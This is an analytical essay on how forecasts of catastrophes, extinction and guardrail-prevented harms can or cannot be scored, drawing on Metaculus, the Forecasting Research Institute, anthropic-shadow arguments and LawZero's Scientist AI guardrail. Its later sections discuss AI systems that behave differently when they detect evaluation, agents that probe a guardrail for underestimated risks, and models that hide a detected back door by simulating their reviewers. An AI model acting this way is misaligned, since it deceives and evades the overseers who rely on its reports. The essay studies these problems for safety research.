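The formula for outcome-dependent scoring gives the size of the error. If the true risk is p, a scorer survives a share a of catastrophes, and every "no" gets scored, the report with the best expected Brier score is pa/(pa + 1 − p):

| Share of catastrophes that leave a scorer | Best report if the true risk is 10% | Best report if the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
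| All | 10% | 1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| A fifth | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| One in 20 | 0.55% | 0.05% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Reweighting the scored catastrophes would correct this only if someone knew the value of a. An evaluator can estimate a for firms by comparing the database with the court records, but nobody has a complete list of global catastrophes to compare with.

Training a world model on such questions pushes it towards the numbers in the table, even if nobody intends this and the model has no stake in the result. The developer can leave out every question that could only resolve as "no", as testers should when building a backtest. This removes the push towards zero, but the model's answers to these questions then depend entirely on what it has learned elsewhere.

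### Metaculus's Ragnarök questions

In October 2018, a Metaculus user started a series of questions about global catastrophes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the same user, explains that a catastrophe reduces the human population by at least 10% within five years, and a near extinction reduces it by at least 95% within 25 years. In September 2023, the forecasts for 2100 gave AI a 6.16% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3.39% chance of causing a near extinction. For nuclear war, the figures were 2.86% and 0.06%.

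These numbers are weighted toward forecasters with better records, typically over hundreds of resolved questions. The weighting helps if skill at those questions carries over to forecasting extinction. The resolved questions can't show whether it does, because none of them was about an extinction that happened.

One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if there is one, will reduce the population by 95% or more. It is scheduled to resolve in June 2101. The community's forecast was 45% in December 2024, but Metaculus was showing 22% by August 2025. The question resolves only if there is a catastrophe, so it will probably never resolve, and whether anyone scores it also depends on the answer. Suppose 45% is correct, and someone is still scoring forecasts after 80% of the smaller catastrophes but only 5% of the near extinctions. A forecaster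 would then get the best expected score by reporting about 5%.

Some forecasters have noticed the incentive. Someone in the post's comments quoted a remark from Metaculus, labelled "pseudo humorous", that the best strategy on extinction is to give the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster gets the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care otherwise. One reader replied that hardly anyone can expect to collect the points in 2100, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh them, but that the incentive may matter on questions with shorter horizons. In a later comment, someone estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that the forecaster will be alive, and a 15% chance that they will then care about the points, for a combined chance of roughly one in 10,000.

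Points can also push forecasts upwards. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* mentions the Ragnarök series only in passing, but it quotes a forecaster on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster said that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would take about five years to arrive, by which time they probably wouldn't care.

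The scoring rule on several platforms made this worse. If a question meant to stay open for a year resolved after two weeks, the forecasts from those two weeks counted as if they had covered the whole year. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks in, and the question otherwise resolves as "no" after a year. An early forecast then has 26 times as much weight if the answer is "yes", so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. According to the article, this error could have applied in full to a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. The loss of scorers in a nuclear war would have had the opposite effect. The two errors would have cancelled out if the chance of a scorer surviving was 1 in 26, but nobody could have known whether it was.

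### Paying before the catastrophe

If a reward after the catastrophe is worthless, the asker can pay in advance. Lehmann describes the simplest version, in which the asker buys the answer unconditionally. The expert then has no reason to lie, but also no financial reason to work hard on the estimate.

A bet paid in advance does reward effort. Suppose that a pessimist and an optimist both value a dollar today as much as two dollars in 2050. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum in 2050 if organized society still exists. A pessimist who puts the risk of collapse at 20% should promise up to $250, because there is a 20% chance of never having to pay. The limit falls to $202 if the pessimist puts the risk at 1%, and to $200 at zero.

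The terms they agree on are therefore some evidence of their beliefs, at least when the risk is large. The $2 difference between a 1% risk and no risk is equivalent to about 0.04 percentage points of annual interest, and doubts about whether the pessimist will repay could easily matter more.

The bet provides no evidence about who is right. Anyone who checks the result in 2050 will find that the pessimist owes the money, even if the risk was 20% and humanity was lucky. A world model also has no use for $100 today.

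### What survival to 2100 would show

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, who have excellent records on mostly short-range political and economic questions, and 89 were experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts from the superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

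| Caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause.

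The experts' forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but waiting won't settle which is closer to the truth. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' Brier score on the 2030 question will be better by only 0.00000004. Survival to 2100 wouldn't be much evidence either, because both groups expected it. It should move someone who considers the two forecasts equally credible from 50% to only 50.7% confidence in the superforecasters'. For dates after 2030, the organizers scored forecasts on how well people predicted each other's answers.

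Forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve soon also doesn't show whose long-run estimates to trust. By 2025, some of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved, and the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on them and estimates of long-run risk. Even if the most accurate forecasters had all given low estimates, trusting those estimates would have required assuming that skill at predicting the next three years carries over to predicting extinction.

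The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. They read, argued and forecast for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

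The participants searched for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their beliefs about 2100. Most of these answers were due by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics doubted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group said they would worry less if several more years passed without one. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

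The small effect makes sense because both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by then at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the skeptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of their disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful, which few questions that resolve by 2030 can test.

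Even in 2100, it would be hard to judge which group's forecast was better. Someone who finds the two groups equally credible today and sees no catastrophe by 2100 should be only about 56% confident in the skeptics' forecast. The institute leaves open how much success on the 2030 questions should increase trust in either group's forecasts for 2100.

### The anthropic shadow

A record of past disasters has the same gap as a record of scored forecasts, because only survivors can compile it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from history therefore underestimate the worst ones. In their simplest example, a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years of human evolution, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the histories in which humans still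 exist, the share that include an eruption is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%.

This is the same scoring formula, with a equal to 0.1. Anyone who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

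Some researchers recommend using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Astronomers can count the asteroids near Earth instead of relying on old craters, and can use what they know about nearby stars to estimate how often stars pass close to the sun. The Moon also keeps craters that erosion would have removed on Earth, but scientists can't yet date many of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago.

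Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could discover a catastrophe in their own past that had permanently wiped out life on Earth. He denies that this biases risk estimates based on the historical record.

Whether a quiet geological past is evidence of low risk depends on whether human survival counts as part of the evidence. Suppose the chance of a Toba-sized eruption per million years is either 10% or 50%, both equally likely beforehand, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Geologists find no eruption in the last million years. If survival is part of the evidence, the chance of finding humans with a quiet past is 90% under the lower risk and 50% under the higher one, so the lower risk becomes 64% likely. If we take survival for granted and ask only how likely survivors are to find a quiet past, the chances are 99% and 91%, and the lower risk is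 only 52% likely. On this second approach, if nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would always find a quiet past, so finding one would not favor either risk.

The shadow appears only in the second calculation, which ignores that a higher risk makes it less likely that anyone would be here. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. One commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* drew a causal diagram of the argument and couldn't see how a shadow could arise. Thomas's conclusion seems more plausible to me in this simple case, though philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

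The same reasoning applies to a world model that has forecast every year for 50 years whether society would collapse. Its scores can't distinguish a true annual risk of 1% from one of 20%. But society would have had a 61% chance of lasting that long at 1% a year, and only about one chance in 70,000 at 20%. If survival counts as evidence, the length of the record is strong evidence against 20%. It does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, at which society would have had a 95% chance of lasting 50 years.

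The record for natural hazards is much longer. If they had posed a 1% risk of human extinction per century, humans would have had about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. Hazards that people have only just created, including advanced AI, have no comparable record.

### Disasters that leave a scorer

Some catastrophes leave more behind than others:

| What is left | Example | Can anyone score a "yes"? |
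|---|---|---|
| Everything outside one firm or region | A bankruptcy or a flood | Yes |
| Most people, but perhaps not the forecasts | A pandemic that kills 10% of humanity | Probably |
| About 400 million people | A 95% fall in population | Perhaps, many years later |
| A few thousand people or none | Extinction | No |

Testers can improve the odds in the middle two rows by keeping copies of the forecasts and scoring rules in several countries, including on paper, but nothing they store will help in the last row.

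A good record of forecasting smaller disasters is useful evidence about extinction forecasts only if we know how the two are related. The forecasts for 2100 suggest that the relationship varies a lot between hazards. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 54 to one. For AI, their ratio was about six to one, and the AI experts' ratio was four to one. A world model could learn from wars how often a conflict that kills a million people grows into one that kills ten million, and still have no basis for choosing between the two AI ratios.

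Even for one hazard, several curves may fit the record of smaller disasters. Suppose disasters have killed at least a million people ten times per century, and at least ten million people three times per century. If each tenfold increase in deaths continues to make them about three times rarer, we should expect 0.9 disasters per century that kill at least 100 million, and 0.27 that kill at least a billion. But the frequency might drop faster at larger sizes, to 0.3 and 0.01. The chance of a century with no disaster above 100 million deaths is 41% on the first curve and 74% on the second, so such a century would barely help us choose between them, even though the first curve predicts 27 times as many disasters that kill at least a billion.

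Asteroids are a better case for extrapolation because the same physics applies to small and large impacts. Ćirković and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency of large impacts from smaller craters and comparing the result with craters elsewhere in the solar system. People may respond quite differently to a small war or AI accident than to a large one, and there is no other planet whose record we can check. How far small disasters can be grouped with large ones is a question about how to describe them.

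### Near misses

If two countries come within minutes of a nuclear war and step back, a question about whether there will be a nuclear war that year resolves as "no", just as it would in a quiet year. A forecaster who said 40% will score worse than one who said 1%, although 40% may have been the better estimate.

Asking about near misses separately recovers some of the lost information. Suppose there have been ten near misses in 50 years and none led to war. The annual risk of war by this route is then 0.2 times the chance that a near miss escalates to war. A world model can build a track record by forecasting near misses, but the chance of escalation is much harder to learn. With no wars in ten near misses, any chance up to about 26% is reasonably compatible with the data, so the annual risk could be as high as 5%. If nobody would survive the war, even this limit depends on counting human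 survival as evidence.

A near miss is also ambiguous, because it may show either that only luck prevented a disaster or that the safeguards work. Investigators can sometimes tell which by counting how many separate safeguards failed and how many remained. A calibration table wouldn't record this evidence about the mechanism.

### Precursors

A precursor is an earlier event that makes a catastrophe more likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking about precursors that resolve within a few years and arranging them in a tree that leads to the catastrophe. One of their illustrations starts with whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, followed by whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045:

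| AI passes by 2030 | Growth above 15% by 2045 | Chance of this path | AI catastrophe by 2070, given this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the results gives an overall risk of 7.4%. By 2045, a scorer could check the forecasts about AI and growth. With many such trees, the scorer could also check whether a model's probabilities for precursors are calibrated, but could not test the last column. If all four probabilities in that column were ten times too high, the overall risk would be 0.74%, and every score up to 2045 would be the same.

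People can still use precursors to see which part of the tree they are in. In the example, the risk rises to 13.4% if AI passes the programming test and falls to 1.4% if it doesn't. This could be a useful warning for anyone who already accepts the last column. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how quickly the predictive links between early indicators and later outcomes will fade.

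People who disagree don't necessarily move closer together when a precursor arrives, either. After the 2022 tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the medians grew from about 1.8 percentage points to five, although their ratio fell from about nine to six.

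Precursors are most informative when a catastrophe can't happen without them. If one kind of extinction requires a particular precursor, it can't be more probable than that precursor. So if a world model with a good record on similar precursors gives this one a 2% chance, that is evidence that the risk of this kind of extinction is at most about 2%. Astronomers can use this argument for asteroids, since an asteroid can't hit Earth without first being on a collision course. For AI, people disagree about which steps are necessary. Some teams in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because many people live in remote places, while others listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and technologies that don't exist yet. An upper limit on the risk from one of these routes doesn't limit the risk from the others. The argument also can't set a lower limit above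 zero, because a precursor can occur without leading to a catastrophe.

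## Harm forecasts that a guardrail prevents from being tested

A guardrail is a check that blocks an action or answer when its predicted probability of harm is too high. LawZero wants the Scientist AI to serve as one. Before an AI agent runs a program or orders a chemical, the surrounding software would query the Scientist AI for the probability that the action will cause a given harm, and would stop the agent unless that probability was low enough. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) recommends not acting if the AI is unsure whether an action would be harmful.

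These forecasts have nearly every problem described so far. If the guardrail blocks the action, the forecast's condition never occurs and the forecast can't resolve. If the action goes ahead, the harm may take years to appear, be too expensive to trace back to the action, or leave nobody to judge the forecast.

These forecasts also have a counterfactual part. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper defines a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by α or more. If α is 0.69, the guardrail blocks answers that at least double the odds, for example by raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 30% to 46%. The system either releases an answer or withholds it, so one of the two forecasts always goes unscored. The examples below use a simpler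 guardrail that blocks any action with a predicted risk of 1% or more.

### What the record of released actions leaves out

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions. The guardrail releases 9,000 of them, with an average predicted risk of 0.2%, and blocks the other 1,000. If the forecasts for the released actions are right on average, about 18 of these actions will do harm. Testers wait long enough to be sure and count exactly 18. Here are two possibilities that fit this record:

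| How often the blocked actions would have done harm | Harms from the 9,000 released | Harms the guardrail prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 1 |
| 30% | 18 | 300 |

In the first case, the blocked actions were half as risky as the released ones, and the guardrail stopped 999 harmless actions to prevent one harm. In the second, it prevented 300 harms. The testers can't tell which case is true, because the blocked actions have no outcomes. Even for the released actions, 18 harms are consistent with a true average risk from about 0.12% to 0.32%.

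The record reveals underestimates of risk more readily than overestimates. If the model badly underestimates an action's risk, the guardrail allows the action and the harm can then be observed. An overestimate can lead the guardrail to block the action, which keeps the mistake hidden, as with the wind projects. The record therefore shows how much harm the current guardrail lets through, provided that the harms appear in time and someone survives to count them.

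It is much less useful for changing the guardrail. An operator considering lowering the limit from 1% to 0.5% can look up what happened with released actions whose forecasts fell between those figures, but one who wants to raise it to 2%, perhaps because users are complaining about blocked actions, has no scored cases above 1% to look up.

### Bail decisions and selective labels

Statisticians know this problem from bail decisions. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing the defendant before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls data "selectively labeled" when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is common wherever an organization screens people in or out.

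Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 cases. The lenient one releases 900 defendants, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 80 fail to return. To test an algorithm, an evaluator takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and counts as detained the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest. This leaves 800 defendants, all with known outcomes. If only 60 of them failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

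The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this study and a later one by Kleinberg and others relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Contraction also gives no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

A guardrail that follows a fixed limit uses only the forecast, which the operator can store. This is an advantage over judges, who notice things about defendants that never enter the record. The defendants they release may therefore differ from detained defendants with similar records.

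*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results under two assumptions, but a guardrail that blocks actions based on their forecasts generally violates one of them. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded description, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The second, which the paper calls strict overlap, is that every description has a chance of being scored that stays above some positive minimum. If the description of an action includes its forecast, the guardrail meets the first assumption but violates strict overlap, because actions with forecasts at or above 1% are never scored. If the description leaves out the forecast and says only "an email to a customer", some of these emails are scored, but they are the ones with lower forecasts. Unless the model's forecasts are worthless, those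 emails don't represent the whole group, which violates the first assumption.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the usual corrections for biased samples often fail when decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the record contains everything the decision-makers knew. It suggests filling in some missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. If every doctor or judge would reject a case, the evaluator assumes that it would have turned out badly. With a guardrail, this would mean counting blocked actions as harmful because several models predicted harm, but those predictions are what the testers were trying to check.

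### Comparing two guardrails

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in lending. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted an AI system to help decide on small loans. When the system rejected an applicant a loan officer had approved, the repayment data showed which decision was right. When it approved an applicant the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment data.

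D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that partly addresses this problem. A randomized trial can show the difference in accuracy between two systems even when nobody can tell how accurate either one is, as long as both are making real decisions. Their work concerns systems in which a person makes the final decision, but the arithmetic is the same for two guardrails.

Suppose an operator randomly assigns 10,000 actions to a strict guardrail and 10,000 to a looser one:

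| Guardrail | Released | Released and harmful | Released and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9,000 | 18 | 8,982 |
| Looser | 9,500 | 38 | 9,462 |

Because the assignment was random, both guardrails received about the same number of harmful actions. The looser one let through about 20 more harmful actions (give or take seven or eight) and about 480 more harmless ones. An operator who knows how bad each harm is and how much each harmless action is worth can choose between the two guardrails without knowing how many harmful actions both would have blocked.

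This works only for guardrails already in use. Suppose the operator has a new version that would release 400 actions blocked by the current one. For each of these actions, one version or the other makes the wrong decision. If all 400 would have done harm, the new version makes 400 more mistakes on them than the current one, and if none would have, it makes 400 fewer. Without further assumptions, the existing record can't narrow this range.

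The trial also assumes that the decision on one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This is reasonable for most loans, but an AI agent may respond to a block by trying slightly different actions until one is allowed.

### Releasing blocked actions on purpose

An operator can restore some overlap by releasing a few blocked actions at random. Suppose it releases 50 of 1,000 blocked actions. If 30% of blocked actions would do harm, the release will cause about 15 harms, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 50 million. If only 0.1% would do harm, there is a 95% chance of seeing none. The operator can also release the actions one at a time and stop after a few harms, so it can learn that the guardrail is useful without causing all 15.

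Smaller risks take many more releases to measure. Ruling out a risk of 1% takes about 300 releases without harm, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. If the guardrail blocks emails that might annoy customers, or refunds that might go to the wrong person, the operator can tolerate some mistakes and compensate those affected. The operator can also make some harms reversible, for example by holding a payment for a day before it becomes final.

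Forecasts about orders for the DNA of a dangerous virus can't be tested this way. If a model is right that each order has a 1% chance of starting an epidemic, releasing 300 of them as a test would start three epidemics on average. Nobody should run this test, even if a lottery selected the orders for release, so the chance of scoring these forecasts is zero.

An operator could release a random 10% of blocked emails and no blocked virus orders. This would give a good estimate of how many harmless emails the guardrail stops, but the record would still lack the actions that could do the most harm.

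Simulation can sometimes show what a blocked action would have done. If the guardrail blocks a program because it might delete a company's customer records, testers can run the program on a disconnected copy of the company's servers to see whether it does. The copy contains everything that determines whether the records survive, so the result is nearly as good as a real outcome. But testers have no copy of the people who might catch a new virus or the traders who might panic at a forged news report. They would have to simulate these people, which raises the same doubt as the simulated drivers in CARLA.

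Simulation is also less reliable when the action is letting an AI agent work unsupervised for a week. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. An agent that behaves well in a simulation it recognizes may not behave well outside it.

### What it means for the predictor to be accurate

Bengio and colleagues try to justify trust in forecasts without needing an outcome for each one. They argue from how the system would be trained. (They have set out requirements for the training, and have yet to build a complete system that meets them.)

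The predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, where n is the number of observations in the training data. The paper's accuracy claims concern the predictor's distance from Pₙ, not from the true frequencies. Suppose the prior and the data support a 0.5% risk for a certain kind of action that actually causes harm in 30% of cases. A predictor that returns 0.5% is perfectly accurate in the paper's sense, and the guardrail will allow the action. More computation brings the predictor closer to 0.5%, but only more informative data or a better prior can move the posterior itself towards 30%.

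A posterior is calibrated on average over all the worlds its prior allows, weighted by their prior probability. Only one of these worlds exists, so the posterior may not be calibrated on the actions a guardrail will evaluate.

Most of the accuracy argument depends on Assumption 4.13, which is about the questions that users and software will put to the predictor once it is in use. The paper assumes, but doesn't prove, that as training continues, the share of these questions on which the predictor differs from Pₙ by more than a small margin shrinks to zero, and so does the margin.

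If the assumption holds, it is valuable for guardrails because it covers questions about blocked actions, since the software has to query the predictor about an action before blocking it. The predictor could therefore match the posterior on these questions even though they never resolve, but no record of outcomes could demonstrate the match.

The assumption's weakness is that it only requires the predictor to match the posterior on a given share of questions. Suppose a guardrail checks a million actions, ten of which could start an epidemic. The predictor could be badly wrong about all ten and still match the posterior on 99.999% of the questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor may be overconfident on rare questions. They also require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which should improve accuracy on those questions as a group but doesn't guarantee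 it on any particular ten.

An agent could also make rare mistakes common by searching for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The 2026 paper leaves such attacks for future work, and Bengio said in his talk that agents will have to be designed not to exploit the guardrail in this way.

### Observable and unobservable statements

The paper's guarantees differ by kind of statement. Proposition 4.16 covers observable statements whose truth follows from the data. For these, the predictor is used as a classifier that outputs "true" when its probability is close enough to one, "false" when it is close enough to zero, and "unknown" otherwise. With enough data and computation, its outputs approach those given by a posterior based on unlimited data. The claim that the hospital's software has a flaw is a statement of this kind if the data include the code, because the code determines whether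 the flaw exists. Working that out could still take a huge amount of computation.

Most statements about future harm don't follow from the data, however much computation is available. Claim 4.18 replaces them with statements about their probability. "This action will cause an epidemic" may be impossible to settle in advance, but "the posterior probability that this action will cause an epidemic is below 1%" is already true or false, because the prior, the data and the rules of probability determine it. This also works for statements about things that can't be observed, such as an agent's intentions.

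A guardrail can then allow for the predictor's error by using a stricter threshold. For example, if the predictor is usually within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior and the guardrail releases only actions with a predicted risk below 0.7%, nearly all of those actions will have a posterior risk below 1%. The paper labels this a claim because it rests partly on informal assumptions, including that the predictor interprets words as people intend them.

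For an unobservable statement, the paper offers at most a correct account of what the data and the prior imply. Suppose that under one theory an agent is honest, under another it is waiting for a chance to steal money, and both theories predict the same behavior so far. The data can't favor either theory, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. A forecast of the harm from giving the agent access to a bank account would depend heavily on that ratio, even if the predictor reproduced the posterior exactly.

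Another difficulty is that the guardrail's questions are about the effects of an intervention, the system's release of an answer. Bengio and colleagues note that their formal model does not yet cover such questions, but they expect that a more elaborate version could.

### Hazards the posterior may not recognize

Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior assigns a high enough risk to dangerous actions, which they call a "separate, credible question". A new kind of virus, for example, may have no close counterpart in the data. The posterior can still assign it a high risk if it spreads by mechanisms found in the data on other cases, but this has to be argued for each hazard.

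Another open question is how small risks add up. If each of the 9,000 released actions independently carries a 0.01% risk of a serious security breach, every action is far below the 1% limit, but the chance of at least one breach is 59%. The paper therefore also needs to assume that the posterior's guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable over the whole period of use. It suggests dividing an overall risk budget among the releases, but leaves the details open.

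The paper's main theorem addresses the separate worry that training might produce a predictor whose errors systematically help cause some harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare and that nothing in the training favors them. They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

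This reasoning is much less reassuring about an action that could do great damage by itself, because a single low forecast could lead the guardrail to allow it. The paper excludes harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. The theorem also measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, so it doesn't account for hazards that the posterior misses.

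### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model might also detect a danger and not report it. Suppose an agent is about to install an update to the hospital's software that contains a back door no human reviewer would find. A model that has detected the back door and reports its own estimate will give a high probability of harm, while a model that has learned to predict what reviewers would conclude will give a low one, even if it has detected the back door too. Developers can correct a model only on updates that reviewers can judge, and on those updates the two models give the same answers.

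Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A latent fact here is one the people asking the question can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about rainfall, but nobody measured sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on whether the sun was shining.

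They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that simulates whoever evaluates it. In this report's terms, the honest system and the simulator differ only on questions outside the support of the developers' record.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely a dishonest system is. It also applies only to training that doesn't favor one system over another when both perform equally well under all conditions, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to the Scientist AI. LawZero's paper, which shares an author with theirs (Francis Rhys Ward), replies to the ELK problem in general but doesn't discuss this theorem.

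The first part of the reply is that the training data would distinguish "a reviewer wrote that the update is safe" from "the update is safe". The guardrail's question would be about the second statement, so predicting the reviewer's opinion would not answer it. During training, whenever someone makes a claim, the system would also have to consider whether they made it because it is true. This would give the system practice at estimating whether claims are true, even where nobody has checked. Finally, the system could list the statements behind a forecast, with a probability for each. If the statements didn't support the forecast, the probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalize this.

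These measures make inconsistency harder, but a system could still consistently interpret "the update is safe" as "careful reviewers would conclude that the update is safe". Bengio and colleagues argue that a mistaken meaning like this would explain the data less well, because it would have to fit measurements, translations and contradictory claims from many sources. Their argument is convincing where the data include back doors that reviewers missed and attackers later used, but less convincing for flaws that nobody ever discovers. Bengio said in his talk that he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of such statements would drift.

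The 2026 paper accepts that its design only partly solves ELK, since a system may have beliefs that it can't put into words. Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. He expects that, with unlimited data and computation, the system would be right whenever it is confident, although it may answer "unknown" to questions whose answers it knows. A guardrail that allows an action only when the system is confident that the risk is low would then block the update with the back door. It would also block many harmless actions, and because these would never be carried out, no outcome could show that blocking them was unnecessary.

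Testers can check the model's honesty directly when they know something that the developers' reviewers don't. They could hide back doors in a random selection of updates, confirm that the reviewers miss them, and see whether the model's harm forecasts rise for those updates. Latent facts can also become observable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846, about one degree from the calculated position.

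A model that passed such tests would be doing more than predicting the reviewers' verdicts. But it might still be predicting what the better-informed testers would conclude, in which case its forecasts would fail on back doors that the testers couldn't find either.

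## Scoring without an outcome: agreement and consistency

When no outcome is available, a scorer can still compare forecasts with each other. Some substitute scores reward a forecaster for agreeing with other forecasters. Others penalize probabilities that can't all be right, such as 80% for a flaw in the hospital's software and 30% for no flaw. Both kinds can be computed immediately, even when learning the outcome would require a long wait, a paid audit or surviving a catastrophe. But it is hard to know how closely a good score is related to the truth.

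### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that never resolve. It works as follows:

1. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. The members of each team discuss the question, and each submits a forecast.
3. The organizer finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer their own forecast is to the other team's median.

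Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and well should do best by looking for the right answer themselves.

Karger and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong when forecasters are rewarded for agreeing. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once all three give the same answer, none of them can gain by switching alone, because a different answer loses the prize. The game therefore has three equilibria, one for each answer, and the one where everyone answers 0 takes the least effort.

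Two of these disappear if Anna always does the serious modeling, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and the prize is worth the work. Everyone must also expect serious work to lead the others to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modeling too. But this reasoning doesn't depend on the true number of deaths. If serious modeling led all three to 500 million and the true number were 50 million, they would still win the prize.

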